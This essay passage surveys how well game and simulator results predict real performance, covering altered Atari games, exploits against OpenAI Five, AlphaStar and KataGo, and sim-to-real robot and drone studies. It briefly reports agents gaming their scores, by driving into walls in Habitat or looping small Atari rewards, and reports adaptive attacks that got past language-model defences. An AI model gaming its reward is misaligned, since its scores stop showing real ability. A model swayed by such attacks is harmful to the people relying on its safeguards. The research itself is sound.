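In 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious trained a standard deep learning agent on Breakout, then tested it with the paddle raised or a wall in the middle of the screen. The agent's score collapsed. Vicarious was promoting a rival system, which did much better on the altered games, but later tests by researchers with no such interest gave similar results.

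Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. Agents trained on as many as 16,000 levels still did somewhat worse on levels they had never seen. Their next benchmark, Procgen, extended the test to 16 games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Procgen with exposing the gap between memorising the training levels and coping with new ones. The gap shrank as agents trained on more levels, so part of the problem with Atari was that agents kept seeing the same few screens.

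A lower score on a new level doesn't prove that the agent learned the wrong thing, because the level may simply be harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) addressed this objection by making the games easier, or at least no harder. They altered the console's memory while the game ran, for example to stop all the traffic in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road. They tested six deep learning algorithms without further training, including the deep Q-network, PPO and IMPALA, a DeepMind algorithm that learns from many copies of a game at once.

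| Change to the game | DQN, normal → altered | PPO, normal → altered | IMPALA, normal → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong: opponent stays still after hitting the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
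| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

An agent can play Pong almost perfectly for the wrong reason. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's, and earlier research had found that agents use it to judge where the ball is. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made it look as if the agent was watching the ball as a person would. When the opponent stops moving, the agent can no longer use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, and it loses most of the points.

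More than 120 people also took part. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. Their average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, which had added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because only the people could keep learning during the test. But that advantage can hardly explain why people did well at crossing a road with no moving traffic while most of the agents failed.

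Not every change lowered scores. In Star Gunner, a shooting game, the deep Q-network's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies stopped moving. IMPALA still scored above the human level on average across the altered games, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games used for the human comparison. New colours had little effect on agents that received a list of objects and positions instead of pixels, but most of these agents still did badly when the rules or movements changed.

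Rankings were unreliable too. In normal Pong, IMPALA and an algorithm called C51 had the lowest scores of the six, but in the altered version they had the highest. The best algorithm in normal Pong was one of the worst in the altered version. The rank correlation between the two sets of Pong scores is −0.81. For Breakout with the red paddle and ball, it is 0.55. Six algorithms are too few for a precise estimate, and five of the altered Pong scores lie within five points of one another.

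### Atari with a real joystick

All these agents played in an emulator that waits for the agent to decide before drawing the next frame. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the benchmark in which the game keeps running while the agent decides. The agent watches a small screen through a camera and uses three motors to move an ordinary Atari joystick. The games still run in an emulator, and square patterns shown beside the picture signal when the agent has scored.

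About 165 milliseconds pass between a signal appearing on the screen and the joystick carrying out the response, not counting the time the network takes to choose an action. That delay is similar to human reaction time, and at 60 frames a second it lasts about ten frames. To account for it, the team designed the agent to send each action before it stops to learn, and gave its network a summary of its own recent actions as well as the camera image. Otherwise the agent uses much the same tools as the deep Q-network, including stored experience and a second copy of the network. It learned all six games the team tried, in runs of five and a half hours, and nobody had to step in during about 145 hours of play.

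The trained agents were much less robust than the method. After each agent had learned for six hours, the team tested it on the robot it had trained with and on a second robot and joystick of the same design. Scores were lower on the second robot in all six games. In Pong the agent moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball, because even a tiny difference in timing could cause a miss. In two games the team let the agents keep learning on the second robot, and their scores improved.

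Javed and colleagues did not run an emulator-trained agent on the robot, so they did not measure how much of its score such an agent would lose. They expect the mismatch between the emulator and a robot to be larger than that between two robots, which seems likely, but they left the test for future work. They also did not measure the effect of camera noise separately from that of delay or small mechanical differences.

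### A test of algorithms, not of agents

Bellemare and colleagues have a good defence against much of this criticism, because they built the benchmark to compare learning algorithms. They proposed that researchers adjust an algorithm on a few games and then test it once on others, where it would have to learn each game from scratch. They used five games for adjustment and 50 for testing. Under this procedure, an agent trained on Pong is not expected to play anything else. The procedure also showed early on that one method, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the games used for adjustment but much worse on the rest.

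The defence is weaker for the way researchers later used the benchmark. Machado and colleagues found that some teams had tuned their algorithms on the whole set of games, or even separately for each game, which defeats the purpose of holding some games back for testing. They also warned that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean progress in AI, since an agent may collect small rewards in a loop and ignore the aim of the game. The benchmark's designers had also hoped it would lead to more than a comparison of algorithms, and described moving on to newer consoles as a path towards "general real-world competency".

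Methods that did well on Atari have a fairly good record on other tasks. PPO and MuZero proved useful outside games, and the Keen Technologies robot learned with techniques that the deep Q-network had made standard. According to Luo and colleagues, DreamerV3, a more recent algorithm, handles more than 150 tasks with one set of training settings, though it too learns a separate agent for each task. These successes do not show that an algorithm with a higher Atari score usually works better elsewhere. That would be hard to test while the ranking of algorithms depends on how one averages their scores across games.

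High Atari scores have been poor predictors of what trained agents can do elsewhere. A near-perfect score at Boxing did not predict even a passable score when the player was red, so it gives no reason to expect competence outside games. Altered games predicted failures better. They showed that agents trained in one fixed setting can come to depend on details a person would hardly notice, and the same weakness appeared on hardware when an agent moved to a supposedly identical robot.

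## How reliable were the agents that beat champions at StarCraft, Dota and Go?

Blüml and colleagues had to alter Atari games to make agents fail. Agents that play against people can fail even when the rules stay the same, because an opponent may play in a way that never came up in training. OpenAI Five beat leading professionals at Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar did the same at StarCraft II. Both then played members of the public. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, later faced opponents that researchers had trained solely to beat it.

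### OpenAI Five and the public

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero and sees only the parts of the map near their team's units and buildings. OpenAI Five had to choose an action about 20,000 times in a game, which lasts about 45 minutes.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains how OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent. Five copies of one network, one for each hero, learned through self-play with PPO. They played 80 per cent of their games against the latest version of themselves and the rest against older versions. Because a win comes only after thousands of actions, the team also rewarded intermediate events such as collecting resources. Training lasted ten months. Firstpost's *OpenAI's five-bot team hands Dota 2 world champions, team OG* (2019) reports that the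 agent had 45,000 years of practice when it met the champions.

OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2. Only 17 of the 117 heroes were available, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and abilities. Instead of seeing a screen, the agent received about 16,000 numbers describing what its team could see at that moment, while a person has to click around the map to gather the same information. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, a little faster than the typical human's 250.

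In August 2018, an early version of OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota agent, won a best-of-three match against five very strong players, four of them current or former professionals. OpenAI (2018) reported that the human team won the third game after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the agent. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. That version was still far from perfect, since a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch for two months on the final version of the game won more than 98 per cent of its games against it.

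Clever strategies could exploit OpenAI's older one-against-one bot, so the company opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days to test whether the new system had the same weakness. Irpan (2019), an AI researcher, predicted that somebody would find a strategy it couldn't handle. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. In 3,140 of those wins the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before the main part began, but excluding them lowers the figure only to 99.0 per cent.

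OpenAI Five's 42 defeats were very unevenly spread across teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. If the agent had had a 99.4 per cent chance of winning every game, the odds of it losing any given three in a row would have been about one in five million. According to ONE Esports, the team with ten wins got them in a row by split-pushing, or attacking buildings in several parts of the map at once instead of gathering for a fight. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, so split-pushing probably worked by denying it those battles.

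People disagreed about how easy the bots were to exploit. A comment quoted in *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords* said nobody had found the easy exploits that work on hand-programmed bots. VentureBeat reported that within days, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to win. Both can be true, since split-pushing took skill. Fewer than one team in a hundred won even a single game, but WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* said two teams seemed to have worked out the best strategy against the bots.

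The disagreement is really about two measures of strength. Average-case performance is the win rate over whichever opponents happen to turn up:

average win rate = Σ (share of games against opponent i) × (win rate against opponent i)

An agent's worst-case performance is its lowest win rate against any opponent. Suppose an agent always beats 99 out of 100 opponents and always loses to the last one. Its average win rate is 99 per cent and its worst case is 0. If the 99 losing opponents copy the winner's strategy, the average also falls to 0, although the agent hasn't changed. The public Dota trial lasted four days, which gave the teams little time to copy one another.

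### Why AlphaStar needed exploiters

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and command hundreds of units in real time, with much of the map hidden. Each player uses one of three "races", which have different units. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe how the agent AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone made it better than 84 per cent of ranked players. It then improved through reinforcement learning against other agents.

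Plain self-play works badly in StarCraft because strategies beat one another in a cycle. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's October announcement of the agent's final version, compares this to rock-paper-scissors: an agent that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, and eventually back to rock, without ever improving. Practising against a mixture of all its past versions stops the cycling. But many of those games are against opponents it already beats every time, and a rare strategy that defeats it hardly affects its average result.

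DeepMind therefore had its agents play difficult opponents more often. If an agent's win rate against an opponent is x, its chance of meeting that opponent is proportional to (1 − x)^p, where a larger p favours difficult opponents more strongly. For example, if p = 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of its games.

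Even this schedule can't prepare an agent for strategies that none of its past versions used. DeepMind added agents called exploiters to find such strategies. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents. League exploiters looked for strategies that would beat the whole population. Frozen copies of both joined the pool of opponents, so the main agents had to learn to beat them. DeepMind sometimes reset exploiters to the imitation stage, which pushed them to look for different weaknesses. In a smaller experiment, adding the exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) takes the need for such a league as a sign of how hard it is to stop agents from overfitting to one style of play and becoming easy to exploit.

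The main exploiters won less often as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later StarCraft II study, concluded from the same results that DeepMind should have used the computing power differently, because the exploiters rarely caught up. An exploiter may fail because there is no weakness left to find, or because it plays too poorly to find the weaknesses that remain.

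DeepMind tested two versions of AlphaStar under very different conditions:

| | December 2018 | 2019, final version |
|---|---|---|
| League training | up to 14 days | 44 days |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss only | all three |
| Maps | one | four |
| View | all visible units on the map at once | through a movable camera, as for people |
| Speed | about 280 actions a minute, 350 ms average delay | at most 22 actions in five seconds, about 110 ms delay plus an average of 370 ms between observations |
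| Result | 10–0 against two professionals | above 99.8 per cent of ranked players |

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of the first matches, says that each agent had experienced up to 200 years of play. The agents played two professionals: Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who was not playing his usual race, and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the strongest players in the world. MaNa then won an exhibition game against a prototype that had to use the in-game camera, though the prototype had trained for only seven days.

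The final version of AlphaStar played on the official matchmaking service under anonymous accounts. Its ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 for the three races, compared with about 6,335 for TLO, so it was roughly as strong as a professional. DeepMind had also removed most of the advantages that made the 10–0 result hard to interpret. But the ratings came from 30 games per race against people who didn't know they were playing AlphaStar and had no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the tests "do not directly measure" how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Nobody held a public trial like OpenAI's, so AlphaStar's worst-case performance is unknown.

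### What came of the two systems

OpenAI hoped that systems able to solve complex video games would be highly general and have uses outside games. Neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar, as trained, has a documented use outside its own game.

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five on Rapid, software that spreads reinforcement learning over thousands of processors, and also used Rapid and the PPO algorithm to train a controller for a human-like robot hand. The controller learned in simulation to turn a block between the hand's fingers. Its network started from scratch and contained nothing learned from Dota, so only the method transferred. The first results with the hand date from 2018, before the match with OG, so they can't be a consequence of that victory. A spokesperson later told VentureBeat that OpenAI was using games less as it moved towards other fields, including language.

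DeepMind suggested weather prediction, climate modelling and safety-critical energy systems as possible uses for AlphaStar's techniques. The clearest reuse of its league training has been in research on other game-playing agents. For example, *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) builds on this method and aims to train the exploiters with less data.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy against it, which is an opponent that learns to exploit one particular agent. The adversary repeatedly played frozen versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own side of the games. The researchers had no access to KataGo's network weights, but they could show the network any position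 and see which moves it favoured. The adversary's tree search used those answers to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won on something close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until the result was settled, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against this patched version and found a much more serious weakness.

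In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo fails to detect the danger to the ring. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often does not show that it is losing until one move before the capture. A human player would see the threat and respond in time.

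More search made KataGo harder to beat, but not by enough:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| none (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 positions a move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary's 72 per cent win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 58 and 84 per cent. Even 58 per cent would be very surprising, because human amateurs beat this adversary.

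KataGo beats professionals, professionals would easily beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because they place every player on a single scale where the higher-rated player is always the favourite. A rating summarises results against ordinary opponents well, but it can't show that a player is vulnerable to an opponent like the adversary.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other people used the same approach against several other leading Go programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo since 2019,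 and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness before, so years of ordinary play had apparently been a poor test of how badly the program could fail.

### How far the defences held

In December 2022 KataGo's training run began to include games that start in the middle of a cyclic attack, though these made up only 0.08 per cent of the total. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched just 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network when that network searched 4,096 positions a move.

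In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In the first, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo, for nine rounds. The second used a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer, David Wu, had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

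| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
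| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't take one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This weakness is unrelated to rings.

All three defences failed against new attacks, though they did help. After nine rounds, the newly trained adversary won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 positions, where the original attack had won 97.3 per cent against the undefended program. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little computing power. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a faster way of generating varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program. But each new attack took less computing power than training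 the program it beat: under 5 per cent as much for the newly trained adversary and 26 per cent for the one from the ninth round.

The declining success of AlphaStar's exploiters is only weak evidence that its main agents were robust, because the KataGo arms race shows that adversaries can do badly against an agent that is still vulnerable. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did fairly badly, but they had got stuck in training. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat the KataGo versions from all three rounds. AlphaStar's main agents may still have been more robust than KataGo, since they trained against a much wider range of opponents.

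People find all versions of the cyclic attack about equally easy to defend against, because once they understand that a ring of stones can be captured, they can apply that to every version. KataGo seems to have learned about the particular rings it was trained on, but not this general idea.

### Where self-play leaves gaps

The transformer also failed, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An agent whose only opponent plays exactly as it does gains little by exploring unusual positions, so it can play millions of games without learning to judge them.

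Søren Riis and Bei Zhou (2026) studied a different difficulty, using the children's game Nim. Players take turns to remove any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The complete theory is a short rule based on writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101 in binary), the middle column contains a single 1, so the player to move can win by reducing the heap of 3 to 1, which makes every count even.

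Programs trained in the style of AlphaZero learned Nim with a few heaps, but their progress slowed dramatically as the number of heaps grew. Neural networks usually improve by picking up partial clues, and Nim offers almost none, because a player who can't see one of the heaps generally can't tell who is winning. In chess or Go, seeing half the board is often enough for a decent guess. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) concludes that learning patterns is not enough and that abstract representations or hybrid approaches may help.

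KataGo's problem resembles the one in Nim, since whether a ring of stones survives can depend on the whole ring rather than any one part. But KataGo learned to handle particular rings once it had examples, so a lack of practice must explain at least some of its failure. Nim shows that more practice won't always help. Good results at chess and Go therefore don't guarantee that the same method will work on a game with much simpler rules.

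### Did this foretell attacks on language models?

Researchers had been fooling image classifiers with specially crafted pictures since 2014. Those classifiers were not consistently better than people, so there was hope that the problem might go away as systems became more capable. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo because it was far better than human players and had trained entirely by playing against an opponent that was trying to beat it. They argued that if even KataGo was vulnerable, a broad range of other systems would be too.

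They were right about language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, but attackers still find inputs that get past the training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such inputs. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. KataGo's defence likewise stopped the attack it was built for but failed against an attacker who could adjust.

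It is less clear that the failures have the same cause. They do in the broad sense that training covers a limited range of inputs and an attacker searches outside it. But a Go adversary can only place stones or pass, while an attacker can send a language model almost any text. A language model also has to follow some of the instructions it reads and ignore others, and Go has no equivalent. So the cyclic attack did not help predict which inputs would work on language models, and a 97 per cent win rate against KataGo can't be used to estimate how often attacks on a chatbot succeed.

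Wang and colleagues attacked a frozen program that they could query as often as they liked, whereas a company that runs a language model can watch for suspicious requests, block accounts and update the model. Tseng and colleagues suggest similar defences for Go programs. But Pelrine beat programs that the adversary had never trained against, so keeping a model's inner workings secret offers only limited protection if an attacker can practise on a similar one.

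## How well do simulators predict physical performance when both are measured?

Robot simulators have a closer real-world match than Go, since no task outside Go is clearly the same task. A robot simulator is a game environment in most respects, but it imitates a physical place. Researchers can test an agent in the simulator, load the same agent onto a robot in the matching room, and compare the two scores. These comparisons are the clearest evidence of how well results in a game-like world predict results in the real one.

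### Nine agents in a laboratory and its copy

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated and physical performance using Habitat, a simulator of building interiors that had hosted a navigation competition in 2019. The agent starts in an unfamiliar room, receives camera images and the distance and direction of a goal, and has to stop within 20 centimetres of it. The team scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into Habitat. They trained nine agents with different sensors and simulator settings. Each agent then drove 15 routes among cardboard obstacles, three times in the virtual copy and three times on a small wheeled robot. The 405 robot runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs take less than a minute.

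The team measured the agents' success rate, which is the share of runs that reach the goal, and their path efficiency. For path efficiency, a failed run scores 0 and a successful run scores the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled. An agent that travels 10 metres when the shortest route is 8 metres scores 0.8.

With the competition's settings, the Pearson correlation between simulator and robot was 0.603 for path efficiency and only 0.18 for success rate. Nearly every agent succeeded almost all the time in the simulator, but their success rates on the robot varied widely, so the simulated rates were a poor guide to which agent was better. Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings. The best one raised the correlation to 0.875 for path efficiency and 0.844 for success rate.

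The change that made the difference was to stop agents from sliding along walls. These are the path-efficiency scores of all nine agents:

| Sensor | Trained with | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | no sliding, full motor noise | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Depth estimated from colour images | no sliding, full motor noise | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
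| Depth camera | sliding, no motor noise | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Colour camera | sliding, no motor noise | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Depth camera | no sliding, half motor noise | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Depth estimated from colour images | sliding, no motor noise | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Depth estimated from colour images | no sliding, half motor noise | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Colour camera | no sliding, full motor noise | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
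| Colour camera | no sliding, half motor noise | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

### Sliding along walls

When an agent drove into a wall at an angle, Habitat slid it along the wall instead of stopping it. Many video game engines do the same because it makes movement smoother for human players. The real robot has bump sensors that stop it. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line cut through an obstacle. An agent could shorten its measured path by driving into things, and Kadian and colleagues found agents that had learned to do this.

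The same flaw also distorted the rankings, because sliding raised some agents' scores more than others'. In the simulated copy of the laboratory, it added 0.36 to one agent's score and nothing to another's. The agent that gained 0.36 scored 0.80, ahead of three agents that did better on the robot. Of the 36 pairs of agents, the simulator put 9 in the wrong order with sliding on and 5 with sliding off. With sliding on, it still put the best agent first, but only by 0.01.

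Sliding also helped agents that had never trained with it, since it let them keep moving after a collision. Agents that had trained with it seem to have relied on it more. On a separate set of scanned buildings, turning sliding off lowered their scores by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.17 for the six trained without it.

### A general benchmark and a matched simulation

Kadian and colleagues had a simulated copy of the room where they tested the robot, but most benchmarks resemble the eventual job much less closely. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*. They compared five neural networks that turn a camera image into numbers a robot's control program can use. With each network, control programs learned to push a cube, reach a position, pick up a bottle and open a drawer.

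The networks' scores on CortexBench, a general benchmark of 17 simulated tasks, had a correlation of −0.475 with their results on real robots. The team also built simulations that resembled the physical set-ups, with similar objects and camera positions and the same number of training demonstrations. Scores in these simulations had a correlation of 0.895 with the results on real robots.

Both figures pool 20 combinations of network and task, so they partly measure whether the same tasks are hard in both places. Someone choosing a network needs to know how the five compare on one task. Within each of the four tasks, the matched simulation still predicted real performance fairly well, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.79. The negative figure also makes CortexBench look worse than it was. The networks' overall CortexBench scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with their average success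 on the four real tasks, so the benchmark didn't help in choosing a network, but it didn't systematically rank the worst ones highest either.

The control programs on the real robots had learned from real demonstrations, and those in the simulations from simulated ones. The 0.895 is therefore evidence that a simulation can predict which method will work, but it doesn't measure whether a program trained in simulation will work on a robot. When Silwal and colleagues moved the simulator-trained programs to the robots, most of them failed. In the reaching task, they had succeeded 80 to 97 per cent of the time in simulation but never succeeded on the real arm. The exception was navigation, where the agents had trained by reinforcement learning in 800 scanned homes. The best one reached its goal in 60 per cent of simulated runs and nine out of ten in a real apartment.

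### Robot arms in 2026

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five robot-control programs that can attempt many tasks from a camera image and a written instruction. It compared their performance in three existing simulators and on a real arm, using nine tabletop tasks with changes in lighting or image quality, layout, wording of the instruction, and objects. The average rank correlation with the real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. Individual correlations varied widely. VLA-Arena's was 1 when the wording changed and 0 when the lighting or image quality did. REALM was also the only simulator whose results correctly showed which kinds of change hurt the programs most and least.

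The same work warns against relying on Pearson correlation when programs have similar real success rates. Suppose five programs all succeed about half the time and each gets 20 attempts. Chance will typically move each measured rate by about 11 percentage points, so the correlation will mostly reflect luck, however good the simulator is. Pearson correlation can also be high when the simulator is mediocre at ranking the programs. With unfamiliar objects, VLA-Arena had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 but a rank correlation of 0.5.

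Two other simulators from 2026 have Pearson correlations of about 0.91 between simulated and real results. In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built simulated rooms from panoramic photographs. They tested four control programs at four levels of difficulty, from familiar scenes and objects to new ones, and averaged the results over three tasks. The correlation among the four programs is at least 0.92 within each level, so the high overall figure isn't just a result of harder levels lowering every program's score in both simulation and reality. But four programs is a very small sample, and simulated success rates on single tasks could be far from the real ones. The best program set out unfamiliar tableware successfully 53 per cent of the time in simulation and 90 per cent in reality. As in the 2023 study, the simulated and real tests used separately trained versions of each program.

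The other high figure comes from SimFoundry, a simulator by Ranawaka and colleagues that reconstructs a scene from a single video. The team ran the same trained programs in the simulator and in the physical world. On three of the seven tasks, they compared only three programs. Three programs with unrelated scores would reach a correlation of 0.9 about one time in seven, so the result for any one of those tasks means little. An average this high over all seven tasks is much harder to attribute to chance.

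### Racing drones

The strongest case of a game-trained agent succeeding in the physical world is Swift, a racing drone. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced it against three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise there. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, including most of those against each pilot, and its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one.

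Swift's control network trained with PPO in a simulator for 50 minutes on a single workstation. It would have flown badly on a real drone, whose position estimates are inaccurate at high speed and which doesn't respond to the air quite as simulated. The team flew an early version around the real track three times, for a total of about 50 seconds, while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's exact position. They used these flights to model both kinds of error, added the models to the simulator and trained the network further. In simulated tests with realistic errors, a racing network trained without this correction could not complete a lap.

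The team needed more real-world data than the 50 seconds suggest, because their model of the aerodynamics also came from motion-capture flights on the race track. Swift was thus an expert on one track under one set of conditions. Its vision system relies on the track looking as it did in training, so a change in lighting can make it fail. Swift had not learned to carry on after a crash, as a human pilot can if the drone still flies. It also took no account of its opponent, and four of its ten defeats followed a collision with the other drone.

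Later drones relied less on external measuring equipment. *On Your Own* (2025) describes one that beat professionals in an arena with such equipment and was competitive with a champion in an arena without it. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes another that knocked out three human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, with one camera and no motion capture at any stage. The team randomly varied the simulated drone's properties during training, often by 40 or 50 per cent, so that the real drone would fall within the range the network had trained on. They did this instead of measuring the simulator's errors precisely, but still used flight recordings to work out the angle of the camera, which shifted after crashes and repairs.

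Bahnam and colleagues also compared simulated and real flights for six versions of their controller. The simulator predicted completion times well but crashes poorly. All six versions finished about 90 per cent of simulated runs, but on the real track, the version that won the main time trial crashed in two of its seven flights, both times because hard manoeuvres had pushed its acceleration sensor past its limit. Errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, which the simulator did not model, caused some of the real crashes. Similarly, the simulated and real rankings for the robot arms in MANIGUARD matched, but their rates of safety violations were almost uncorrelated.

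### Did tuning inflate the correlations?

The high correlations come from simulations of the same task, with a similar scene and the same kind of robot. The simulations' developers also used data from the real set-up, such as scans, photographs or videos. One objection is that if researchers adjust a simulator until it agrees with a few agents' real scores, that agreement is weak evidence that it will predict the next agent's score.

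This objection applies only to some kinds of tuning. Matching the camera angle or the shape of a table uses no information about which agent did best, so it cannot fit the simulator to the agents' results. Choosing the settings with the highest correlation does use that information. Kadian and colleagues chose among 22 settings this way and reported the correlation for the same nine agents, without testing any new ones. If all 22 settings had been useless and unrelated to one another, the best would typically have reached a correlation of about 0.64 by chance.

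Luck is unlikely to explain most of their improvement, however. The winning settings differed from the competition's only in turning sliding off, and there was a good physical reason to do that regardless of its effect on the correlation. The result for path efficiency also doesn't depend on any single agent. Leaving out each of the nine in turn gives correlations between 0.83 and 0.91 with sliding off, and between 0.47 and 0.79 with it on. Less reassuringly, the search also favoured a simulator with no motor noise, although real motors are noisy. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model was wrong, but the search may also have picked a setting that happened to fit.

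SimFoundry is better evidence against the objection, because Ranawaka and colleagues did not adapt the control programs to the simulator before testing them. They also tested PolaRiS, a rival simulator, without the brief training on simulated data that its developers recommend for each program. Its average correlation was more than 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PolaRiS, but it suggests that some simulators depend heavily on this training.

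Too much adjustment can make simulated results less like real ones. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, training the programs on ten simulated demonstrations per task raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. With 20 demonstrations, the programs' weaknesses in the simulator resembled their real ones less than they did without the extra training. The choice of ten is open to the same objection as the choice of settings for Habitat, because it was based on the results of the same five programs.

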